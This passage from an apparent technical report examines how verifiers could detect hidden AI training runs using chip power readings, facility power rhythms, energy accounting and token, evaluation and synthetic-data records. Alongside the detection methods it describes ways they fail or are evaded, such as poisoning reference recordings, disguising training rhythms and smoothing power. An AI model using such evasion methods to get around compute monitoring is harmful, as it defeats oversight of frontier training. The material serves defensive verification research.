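A verifier can also compare a chip's physical readings with those recorded during declared work. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors read the code to confirm that a chip is doing approved work, and record its power draw or network activity at the same time. They would then monitor only the physical readings, and check the code again if the readings departed from the recording or the workloads changed substantially. To pass this check, hidden training has to produce readings like those of a particular declared job, which is harder than merely not looking like training.

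An internal reviewer may already have the code access this method requires. But Scher and Thiergart doubt whether inspectors could be confident that the code they were shown was the code running on the machines, and an internal reviewer has the same problem if the suspects control those machines.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with a Rogowski probe on one H200 NVL. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating tokens with one small model of 168 million parameters. The recordings, which also covered training and other work, total 23.4 hours over several days.

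His detector is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the recordings of declared work at random. An unusual five-second window is separated from the rest after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared-work recordings. The two sets of recordings together form the reference. Kimpson gave the detector no examples of training.

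The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including those where the training was disguised. The test covered five kinds of disguise, such as alternating training with inference, running both at once and changing the timing of training steps. The detector also flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a separate test day.

Kimpson then ran the detector continuously on that day's recordings. A new window started every second, and the detector raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The detector caught all of them. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began with an alarm already on.

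The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent only 28.5 minutes generating tokens and never read prompts as declared work that day. No false alarms occurred while it generated tokens, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. The result is therefore good evidence that the method raises few false alarms on an idle chip, but little evidence of how it would perform on a busy serving cluster.

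### Loud and silent failures

The method depends on the quality of its reference, and Kimpson deliberately damaged it in several ways. He calls a failure loud if it causes alarms on declared work, because the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the detector misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

Leaving a workload out of the reference usually causes obvious false alarms. The detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time when the reference contained only token generation, and it flagged every window of prompt reading when the reference lacked that workload. An honest company would soon notice the alarms and record the missing workload.

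An incomplete reference can also cause the detector to miss hidden training without any warning. In one test, the trees were fitted only to token generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The trees scored the idle windows as very unusual, which raised the threshold. Hidden training then scored below it, and the detector missed all 188 episodes. This can happen by accident, since a reviewer could easily add a new workload to one set of recordings and forget the other.

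Insiders can also keep the detector from raising an alarm by running training during the reference recordings. Adding just 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold hid the training run that most resembled declared work. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the windows used to build the trees, the detector no longer flagged a separate fine-tuning run at all, although it still flagged LoRA.

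A verifier can look for silent failures by running a known training job and checking whether it triggers an alarm. The table shows what the result of such a test would have been. The second column is for training that ran at the same time as inference.

| Reference | Hidden training flagged | Alarms on declared work | Known training flagged |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Complete | 100% | Rare | 100% |
| Idle time used only to set the threshold | 0% | None | 0.17% |
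| Some training among the threshold recordings | 0% of the hardest run | No increase | Over 99.6% |

A detector that misses known training is broken, but passing this test doesn't prove that it works, as the last row shows. Undisguised training looks very different from inference, so it can stay above a raised threshold while better-hidden training falls below it. Kimpson therefore recommends test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier then has to guess what that training would look like, which brings back part of the problem the method was meant to avoid.

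### Workloads that change every week

An AI company regularly changes its models, serving software and experiments, and each change can alter the current. Wang and colleagues found that power traces recorded during serving depended on the model, the length of prompts and answers, the number format and the hardware. The pattern of arriving requests had the largest effect on the shape of the trace. When requests arrived sparsely or unevenly, the steepest changes in power were about twenty times steeper than under a constant load. The same model on the same chip could therefore produce different traces at different times of day.

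Measurements of the same workload vary from day to day. Kimpson built small references, each from about four minutes of token generation on a single day. On average, they flagged 29% of windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. His full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 token-generation windows, but three of the five runs tested had also been used to build it. A reviewer should therefore record each workload on several days. If the workload changes weekly, this could take most of the week before the recordings go out of date.

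A classifier that learns to recognise training seems better suited to frequent changes, because a new serving job doesn't have to match an earlier one. But it can still fail on honest work it has not seen. Kimpson rebuilt both of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and applied them to his own recordings. The version trained on disguises labelled every window of prompt reading as training, although prompt reading was the only kind of inference in its training data. The version trained on ordinary work mislabelled 2.4% of those windows, but it completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the chip. Kimpson's equipment differed from theirs, and his rebuilt method reached 91% accuracy on their own traces, so this is not a clean test of their classifiers.

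A classifier he trained on the monitored chip, with the declared work among its examples, caught all three shared runs. It flagged 1.5% of token-generation windows, compared with 0.6% for the isolation forest. Both approaches therefore seem to need recordings of the company's own work, and the classifier also needs examples of training.

The isolation forest and the classifier differ most in what an alarm means. During undeclared non-AI work, the isolation forest was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. The isolation forest's alarms were correct by its own standard, which is whether the work was declared. But its scores for hidden training, open training and non-AI work all fell in the same narrow band, so a reviewer can't use them to decide which alarms to investigate first. At a company that changes its workloads every week, most of these alarms would probably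 come from honest updates. If a hidden run began in the same week as a major release, its alarm could be one among thousands.

Comparison with a reference makes most sense for accelerators that serve the same model for months. Companies plan their releases, so a reviewer could record a new version on test machines before it reaches customers. Evaluation sweeps and synthetic data jobs change more often, so a classifier is probably the better first check for them, provided the reviewer keeps adding recordings of honest jobs. For declared experiments, the reference would have to include training, and Kimpson's tests show that a detector built on recordings of training can stop flagging training.

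### From one card to a cluster

Both studies used a single H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many large clusters use accelerators mounted on a shared board, with no separate cable to clamp a probe around. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip precisely may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between the chip and its power supply. They also suggest using one sensor per rack, which would be cheaper but less accurate. Neither study tested a probe that covered several chips at once.

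A company wouldn't need a probe on every chip to look for a frontier run. If a reviewer fitted probes to 30 randomly chosen chips in the illustrative fleet, where a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 7.6% of them, the chance that at least one belonged to the hidden run would be

1 − (1 − 0.076)³⁰ ≈ 91%

With 60 probes it would be about 99%. This works only if the people assigning jobs to chips don't know where the probes are, which would be hard to keep secret in a building full of technicians. It also assumes that the detector can recognise one chip's share of a very large run, which nobody has tested.

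The optimiser step may be much harder to see when many chips share the training state. In the experiments, one chip updated the whole model or the whole adapter. If 1,024 H100s share the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model, each updates only about 68 million weights. At 28 bytes per weight, the memory traffic takes about 0.6 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule averages the signal over 20 milliseconds, so it could miss such a short dip. The chips would also draw less current while they waited for one another's gradients, and those pauses might be easier to detect. But chips serving a model also pause, and the single-chip recordings include no gradient exchange, so a classifier couldn't learn the difference from them.

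Another weakness of the evidence is that the researchers in both studies chose the disguises in advance and did not adjust them after seeing what the detector caught. Kimpson also left out disguised LoRA, which had been the hardest case for the earlier classifiers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might also finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its electrical pattern, freeing chips for something else.

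In Kimpson's tests, an adaptive operator would have had to lower a hidden run's score only slightly to get below the detection threshold. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, but it was based on only two short recordings, and resampling them could raise it to 0.641. The best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658. With a larger model, many chips and a varied stream of requests, scores for declared work could easily vary by more than the difference between that score and the threshold.

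## Power measured for a whole facility

A meter on a building's electricity supply covers every chip inside, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which ones a hidden run might use. But the meter records only total power, so it can reveal a hidden run only if the run changes that total in a recognisable way.

### A rhythm that thousands of chips share

Training changes a facility's total power because its chips all pause together to exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a large training job on H100 servers and reports that a GPU's power can fall from near its rated level almost to its idle level during a pause.

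If the power draw of 1,000 servers varies by one kilowatt each, and they all rise and fall together, the total varies by 1,000 kilowatts. If they vary independently, most of the highs and lows cancel out, and the total varies by only about 32 kilowatts (√1,000 times one kilowatt). Serving is closer to the second case because copies of a model answer separate requests and don't need to synchronize.

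*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, each limited to 1,020 watts. If every chip's power fell by 30% during the pause in each training step, the site's load would drop by about 25 megawatts each time.

The rhythm can also drift substantially. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of production clusters in which overheating and congested links reduced speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes shifted it by another 1% or 2%. A run that starts at one step per second may therefore be at 0.8 steps per second an hour later, and a detector tuned to the original frequency would miss it.

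### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to follow a changing rhythm. It starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The software cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), divides each strength by the frame's median and takes the logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high where one frequency stands out from the others.

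Training appears on the chart as a bright line that wanders up and down, while serving produces scattered bright spots. The tracker looks for the path from the first frame to the last with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for moving keeps the tracker from jumping to the brightest spot in every frame, which would give a high score even on pure noise. Moving one step (0.0625 Hz) is worthwhile only if it leads to a line that is at least 2.7 times as strong, or that stays brighter for several frames. The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best path without trying all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible ones. The best path to any point must extend the best path to some point in the previous frame, so the software can work forward one frame at a time.

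The tracker raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm. In one example of serving, the best path scored 0.73.

### Detection rates in simulated power

All the power traces in these tests came from a computer model, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They took the training part from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which built it to study how data centres affect the electricity grid. Based on published measurements, it assumes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, with computation filling 55% to 80% of each step and power falling by an average of 30% during the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues added the drift and wrote the serving model. They based the serving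 model on how serving software schedules requests, but did not check it against real serving power.

In each test, one job, either training or serving, had 90% of the facility's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz.

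The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second and to 32% with one-second averaging. This is because power that rises and falls once a second has the same average over any full second. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

A company's existing power readings may not be detailed enough. At the Meta site, the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs them only every few seconds. The electricity company may have better data. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the instruments grid operators use to track disturbances commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. In about a year of such records, the Virginia utility Dominion found a data-centre load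 that rose and fell about 0.4 times a second. Engineers had at first mistaken it for a stability problem. An internal reviewer who suspected a hidden run could ask the utility for its records, which insiders couldn't edit.

The largest runs may be too slow for the tracker as tested. Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per step, or 0.16 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches. Choukse and colleagues say that power drops can come anywhere from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Sharp drops also produce weaker signals at multiples of the basic frequency, some of which would fall inside the range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether the tracker could find such a run from these weaker signals alone. They note that a verifier can search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

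### Disguises and a day of evidence

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid more than a quarter of windows from the tracker. That disguise varies the amount of work in each training step so that no regular rhythm remains. Its strongest version hid 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the chips.

Disguising a run this way makes the model learn less from the same computation. To measure this, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. The disguised run needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings. If the 93% increase applied to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would need about 73,000 H100s for 90 days (15% of the illustrative fleet of 500,000) instead of 38,000. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the one in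 this test, and nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for them.

Two of the disguises that failed in the simulation may work better in practice. One mixed the run with other work, and the tracker still detected it when it used only a fifth of the facility's peak power. But the other work was also training and fine-tuning, so the tracker may have been following those jobs instead. The other disguise raised power during the run's pauses, but the tracker may again have been following small training jobs in the background, whose power use had its own rhythms. In a separate test, three classifiers detected every run that drew half the metered load. A hidden run in a large building might draw only a tenth, so a verifier would do better to meter each row of machines than the whole site.

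Judging each window separately also causes too many false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day from every meter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from successive windows.

They first compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows of declared work. If p is the share of those windows that score at least as high, counting the new window as one of them, it contributes a factor of

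1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that only 1% of declared work could match gets a factor of 5. A window that 25% could match gets a factor of 1, and more ordinary windows get less than 1. The verifier multiplies the factors throughout the day and raises an alarm if the product ever passes 1,000.

For honest work, all values of p are equally likely, so the factor averages 1 and each window is like a fair bet. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 0.1%, even if the verifier checks the product every five minutes for months. An undisguised run could trigger the alarm in two consecutive windows, because a window that scored above all 5,000 comparisons would give a factor of 35.

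The table shows how quickly this test caught 200 simulated runs that used the strongest disguise.

| Time observed | Disguised runs caught |
|---|---:|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Nearly all the runs that went undetected for the full day would have stayed undetected indefinitely, because their windows looked so much like serving that the product did not grow on average. The disguise worked this well only at certain step rates. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, so a verifier who restarted it every morning on 100 meters could expect about one false alarm a week.

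The low false-alarm rate depends on the windows being independent, which they may not be in a real facility, where one unusual job can run for weeks. If such a job had its own steady rhythm, every window would repeat the same error, and a day of evidence would make the verifier more confident in a false alarm.

### Other causes of the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rise and fall in power, which can have causes other than training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of them, including scientific software that repeats the same calculation, requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a fault-like oscillation in a power controller. Each of their three classifiers labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. Faster sampling or a better classifier wouldn't solve this, because no method that uses only the power trace can distinguish two jobs that produce the same one. Offline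 inference with repeated batches could also cause false alarms.

Some rhythms come from the hardware. On an A100, the chip's power management produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the chips' controllers are not synchronised with each other. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' combined signal would be about 100 times that of one chip, while the signal from synchronised training would be 10,000 times that of one chip. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. An operator who knew the list could try to hide training by running it at one of those frequencies.

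Testing any of this properly requires measured power from real clusters, and little of that data is public. Large cloud companies rarely disclose it because they consider it commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues, who released their own recordings of H100s. These have ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker, but the training jobs used at most 16 machines with four GPUs each. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found 19 sets of field observations, most about how data centres respond to grid faults. Choukse and colleagues' trace comes from a large production job, and its strongest fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which fits Ko and Zhu's model fairly well. But it has no matching trace from serving that could be used to measure how often the tracker would raise a false alarm.

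Fluctuations in the chips' power draw probably reach the facility's meter unless someone has installed equipment to remove them. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) fed a recorded GPU workload into a simulation of a data centre's electrical system. The main fluctuations, at 1 to 2 Hz, reached the grid connection, and some grew stronger on the way.

### Smoothing installed to protect the grid

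The power swings that help a verifier can damage generators and other grid equipment, so operators have strong reasons to remove them. The utility Southern Company already limits fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts at a facility's grid connection, according to Cheerla. If each chip draws 700 watts and power dips by 30%, 38,000 H100s would swing by about 8 megawatts, and the 191,000 needed for a run the size of Grok 4 would swing by about 40. A rule like this would force the operator of a record-sized run to smooth its power, but might not affect a smaller run.

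Some companies smooth the load with software that gives the chips pointless work during the pauses. Meta ran such a program on a training cluster that spanned a whole region, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely while slowing the job by less than 3%. Microsoft built a similar program with an overhead under 5%. Oracle's program, described in the company's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, responds within a few milliseconds.

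Nvidia has built power smoothing into its hardware. The GB200 lets operators set a minimum power level of up to 90% of the chip's rating. When Choukse and colleagues simulated that setting on their recorded trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks with capacitors in their power supplies, which charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute. In a test on a language-model training job, these power supplies reduced peak demand by 30% and largely eliminated variations in the power drawn from the grid. Nvidia says the same power supplies are coming to GB200 racks.

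The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, which may not be enough to hide a slow rhythm. A 30% dip on a chip drawing 1,200 watts is 360 watts. If computation takes two thirds of a one-second step, levelling the load requires

2/3 × 1/3 × 360 watts × 1 second = 80 joules per chip

For a step of 6.2 seconds, the figure is about 500 joules. On these assumptions, the capacitors would weaken a one-second rhythm but leave most of a six-second one. A weaker rhythm can still be detectable. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, removing half the signal around the training frequency had almost no effect on the tracker's performance, while removing at least 90% in the middle of the tracker's range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

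Larger energy stores could smooth slower swings in power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) says that capacitors in racks smooth changes lasting from milliseconds to seconds, while batteries for a whole facility can cover minutes. Oracle says it combines energy storage with hardware and software controls at its gigawatt-scale sites. The equipment isn't especially expensive. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype with $3,500 of parts, described in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). At that price, the parts for 38,000 H100s would cost about $9 million, compared with at least $125 million for the computing time. A few insiders could hardly install thousands of these devices unnoticed, but they could benefit from ones the company had already bought for legitimate reasons.

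If the smoothing comes from capacitors or batteries, the verifier can put the meter between them and the chips, where the power still rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither placement helps against software smoothing, which keeps the chip's own power draw steady by running pointless work. A reviewer could instead look for the smoothing program, which has an obvious purpose on a large training cluster but much less on machines recorded as serving.

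### Whether energy limits hidden computation

A verifier could look at total energy instead of the rhythm. If the declared work accounts for only part of the electricity used, the rest might be hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work this check could miss even if the meter were perfect and the declared work took place.

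The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an A100, the number format alone changed the cost by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two. Clock speed and voltage matter as well, though Kimpson and colleagues couldn't vary them in their tests. A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have used at its most expensive. An operator who does the declared work more cheaply can spend the difference on something else:

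hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of energy per operation + uncertain overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead, the energy a chip uses when it isn't computing, also varies. The hidden work must also fit into the chip's idle time.

In the worst case, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Its cost could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while hidden work on 8-bit numbers could cost as little as 0.51. The uncertain overhead could pay for hidden work equal to another 26% of capacity. As a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format, the limit is therefore

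0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The chip has room for this because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the remaining 58% of its time it can do 1.16 times as much work as it could do full-time at 16 bits. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire assumed capacity.

Real schedules may never reach that limit, because the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work would all have to use as little energy as possible at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one with extra work added. The most they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

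Further checks and assumptions lower the upper limit. Each row of the table keeps those above it.

| What the verifier can check or assume | Hidden work that energy can't exclude |
|---|---:|
| The declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured blocks of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm, with data loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

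The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet provide. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. Assuming that hidden training must use 16-bit numbers lowers the first figure to 0.66. That assumption is reasonable for an A100 but less safe for newer chips, since some developers already train at 8-bit precision. All the measurements come from the built-in energy readings of A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole facility.

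Even the lowest figure would be too high to rule out many frontier runs. In the illustrative fleet, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 7.6% of the chips at 34% of their peak speed, or 2.6% of the fleet's capacity. If the limit of 5.9% applied to the whole fleet, the run could be more than twice as large and still fit within it. Electrical power is therefore better evidence of the kind of work a building is doing than of the amount, which a verifier still has to determine from chip-hours and job records.

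## What serving, evaluation and synthetic data work should leave behind

Genuine inference produces text that somebody usually wanted, so a verifier can check a job by asking for its results as well as by measuring the chips it ran on. If the records list 10,000 accelerators as answering customers for a day, there should be requests, answers and bills from that day, in quantities that fit that many accelerators.

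### Records that serving leaves with other people

Live serving is the easiest declared use to check because people outside the company take part in it. Many customers pay by the token, so the finance department has a token count that doesn't come from the engineers running the cluster. Free users and the company's own staff also use the models, so the bills cover only part of the serving work. But the billed share should be fairly stable, and a sudden jump in unbilled use needs an explanation.

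Demand also follows a daily cycle, although software agents working overnight flatten it. If a cluster's power use stayed level at night while requests fell by half, the chips were probably doing something other than serving requests. That could be legitimate. For example, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists a system called ROSE that borrows idle serving GPUs for reinforcement learning. An honest company would have a record of such borrowing.

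Response-time targets limit how many chips insiders could take for a hidden run. A service that needs 9,000 of its 10,000 chips at the busiest hour can't lose 4,000 without making customers wait. The hidden run would have to stop whenever demand rose, or the company would need far more serving capacity than its customers used.

Answers to customers also have to leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later ask the company for the data behind any hash. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device is still only a design, but a company's ordinary network counters could already support a simpler check.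 Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes, so for 500 billion tokens:

500 × 10⁹ × 200 bytes = 100 TB

If the counters showed only 40 TB leaving the building that day, the token log would look doubtful. That wouldn't prove the log false, because some services put several tokens in one message and some customers receive a whole answer at once. A reviewer would first have to measure the usual ratio of bytes to tokens. The proposed taps are meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but a secret model could stay inside. For finding a hidden run, the taps would be useful mainly as an independent count of genuine output.

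### Counting tokens

Suppose the records list 10,000 accelerators as serving, and each should produce 1,000 tokens a second. In a day, the cluster should produce:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 864 billion tokens

If the logs show 500 billion, 42% of the expected output is missing, about what 4,200 accelerators would produce in a day. If these were H100s, they would need more than two years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but nine clusters with the same gap could do it in 90 days. Insiders would need 1,900 chips, less than half the gap in one cluster, to train an existing model further with 1% of Grok 4's compute.

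The rate of 1,000 tokens a second is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, two H100s serving a single user would each write about 24 tokens a second. At 34% utilisation, each could read about 2,400 tokens a second. A reviewer who chose the wrong rate could find a huge gap when the cluster's operator was honest, or miss one when the operator was not. It would be safer to measure the rate by replaying a sample of real requests on a few servers the reviewer controls, and to repeat the measurement whenever the model or serving software changes.

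Even with the right rate, several innocent causes can leave tokens missing, and the reviewer should exclude them before suspecting anyone.

| Innocent cause | Why the log shows fewer tokens | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours and spare capacity | Chips are idle | Power readings and request times |
| Repairs, restarts and new releases | Chips are unavailable | Maintenance and release records |
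| Long prompts | Chips spend time reading tokens that the log may not count | Prompt lengths |
| Unseen output | The log may omit hidden reasoning, abandoned answers and rejected drafts | Counters in the serving software |
| Fast-response targets | Chips handle fewer requests together | Batch sizes and waiting times |

Rejected drafts come from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The chips process every drafted token, but the user sees only the accepted ones.

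These corrections can account for most of a gap. Suppose the chips were idle or under repair for 20% of the day, and long prompts cut the rate to 800 tokens a second:

10,000 × 0.8 × 800 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 553 billion tokens

The shortfall is now under 10%, equivalent to about 770 chips working all day. Someone could hide a run by overstating any of the corrections, so the reviewer should base each one on a source the suspects don't control. For example, a power meter is better evidence of idle time than the software that assigns the jobs. The reviewer should also compare clusters. If one of ten serving clusters loses almost half its time to idleness and repairs while the others lose 20%, the reviewer should examine it more closely.

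Insiders could also inflate the logged token count by adding entries for requests that never happened, or by generating text with a small model and recording it as the output of a large one. A log that shows the full 864 billion tokens is therefore weak evidence unless the bills or the network counters match it.

### What evaluation and synthetic data should produce

A reviewer can use the questions and answers from an evaluation sweep to estimate how much computing it should have taken. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of 5,000 questions and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt:

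5,000 × 20 × 10,000 = 1 billion tokens

At 1,000 tokens a second, that takes about 280 accelerator-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 83 million, so insiders who recorded it as evaluation would have to invent about 300,000 such sweeps in 90 days. If the model worked as an agent and used a million tokens per attempt, they would still have to invent about 3,000, or 33 a day.

If an evaluation sweep was genuine, someone should have wanted the results, so a reviewer can ask who requested it and what they did with the scores. The reviewer should also ask for the model's answers, because scores alone are easy to fabricate. Regrading a sample of the answers takes little work and shows whether they support the recorded score.

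Synthetic data generation should leave files. At four bytes per token, a full day's output from the 10,000 accelerators would take up about 3.5 TB, which is easy to store. Disguising the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP as synthetic data generation would require a false record of 100 trillion tokens. That would fill 400 TB, three times as much as the dataset the model learned from. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so a real generation job with the same accelerator-hours might produce only a third as many tokens, which would still equal the whole training set.

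A shortage of stored text doesn't prove deception, because developers often generate many candidates and keep only the best. Insiders could also fill a disk with copies or with text from a much smaller model, so a reviewer can search for duplicates and have the declared model regenerate a sample of the text. If a later training job read the files, the reviewer can confirm this from the job's logs and with its owner. Some honest datasets turn out to be useless, but a team that generated tens of trillions of tokens and never tried training on any of them would need a good explanation.

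### Why offline inference is better cover than serving

No customer complains if an evaluation sweep or a synthetic data job never happens. The size of these jobs is also a matter of judgement. Outsiders can see roughly how popular a chatbot is, but they can't tell whether its developer needed 10 trillion synthetic tokens last quarter or 50 trillion. If the research manager who decides how much to generate knows about a hidden run, the run's paperwork could be entirely in order.

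Physical measurements are also less reliable for offline work, because its power use can look like that of training. An insider whose training job raised an alarm could therefore plausibly claim it was offline work. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers that only process prompts under constant load may also have a training-like power cycle, so the same problem may affect some live serving.

Offline inference is easier to review than customer traffic in one respect, because a company can keep and read everything that its own evaluation and data jobs produce. Customers' conversations are private, and the company may have promised to delete them. The company could also require a short statement before any large offline job begins, naming the model, the approximate number of tokens, where the output will go and a person outside the team who wants it. An honest researcher could write this in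 a few minutes. Insiders hiding a training run would later have to show the output they had declared, and producing it with the declared model would use the accelerator-hours they wanted for the hidden run.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because it combines a large amount of inference with real training. In each cycle, the model attempts tasks, its attempts (called rollouts) are scored, and its weights are updated. The machines that generate the rollouts must receive the new weights before they start the next batch or soon afterwards.

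Rollouts take up most of a run's time when answers are long, and much less when answers are short. In Gholipour and colleagues' own measurements, rollouts took about half of each cycle. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of two Cantonese models, gives figures for one stage with short answers and another with long ones. *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025) propose ways to speed up rollouts and report how much of a run's time rollouts took before the speedup.

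| Source | Kind of run | Share spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---:|
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Short answers, larger and smaller model | 23% and 37% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary and longer answers | 49% and 58% |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Long answers, smaller and larger model | 81% and 87% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code and mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% and 91% |
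| *History Rhymes* | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

Most of these figures are shares of time, and the share of arithmetic can be very different. By the formulas used earlier, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it once takes about 6N. If training uses every token once, then:

share of arithmetic spent writing = 2N ÷ (2N + 6N) = 25%

A run that spent 85% of its time on rollouts would therefore do three quarters of its arithmetic in the other 15%. The chips work slowly during rollouts because they spend much of the time moving data or waiting for the longest answers to finish. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. A reviewer who looked only at hours would conclude that the job was mostly inference, even though most of its operations were training. Training's share of the arithmetic would be smaller if the developer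 discarded many of the answers, because the chips would generate those tokens without training on them.

Some systems run rollouts and updates on separate machines, which makes random inspection less effective. In the earlier example, 30 probes of randomly chosen chips had a 91% chance of finding at least one used in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If only 15% of the run's chips performed updates, the chance of finding at least one of those chips would fall to 29%, and the reviewer would need just over 200 probes to raise it back to 91%.

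The machines that perform the updates still show the ordinary signs of training, such as backward passes, optimiser state and, if they hold more than one copy of the model, gradient exchange. But they are hard to find among the much larger number of machines that only run inference.

The inference machines also differ from genuine servers because their weights keep changing. In the long-answer stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical cycle took about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. A company might update the model it serves every few weeks, but it has no reason to do so every 15 minutes. Regular hashes of the weights in memory would reveal these changes if insiders couldn't forge the hashes.

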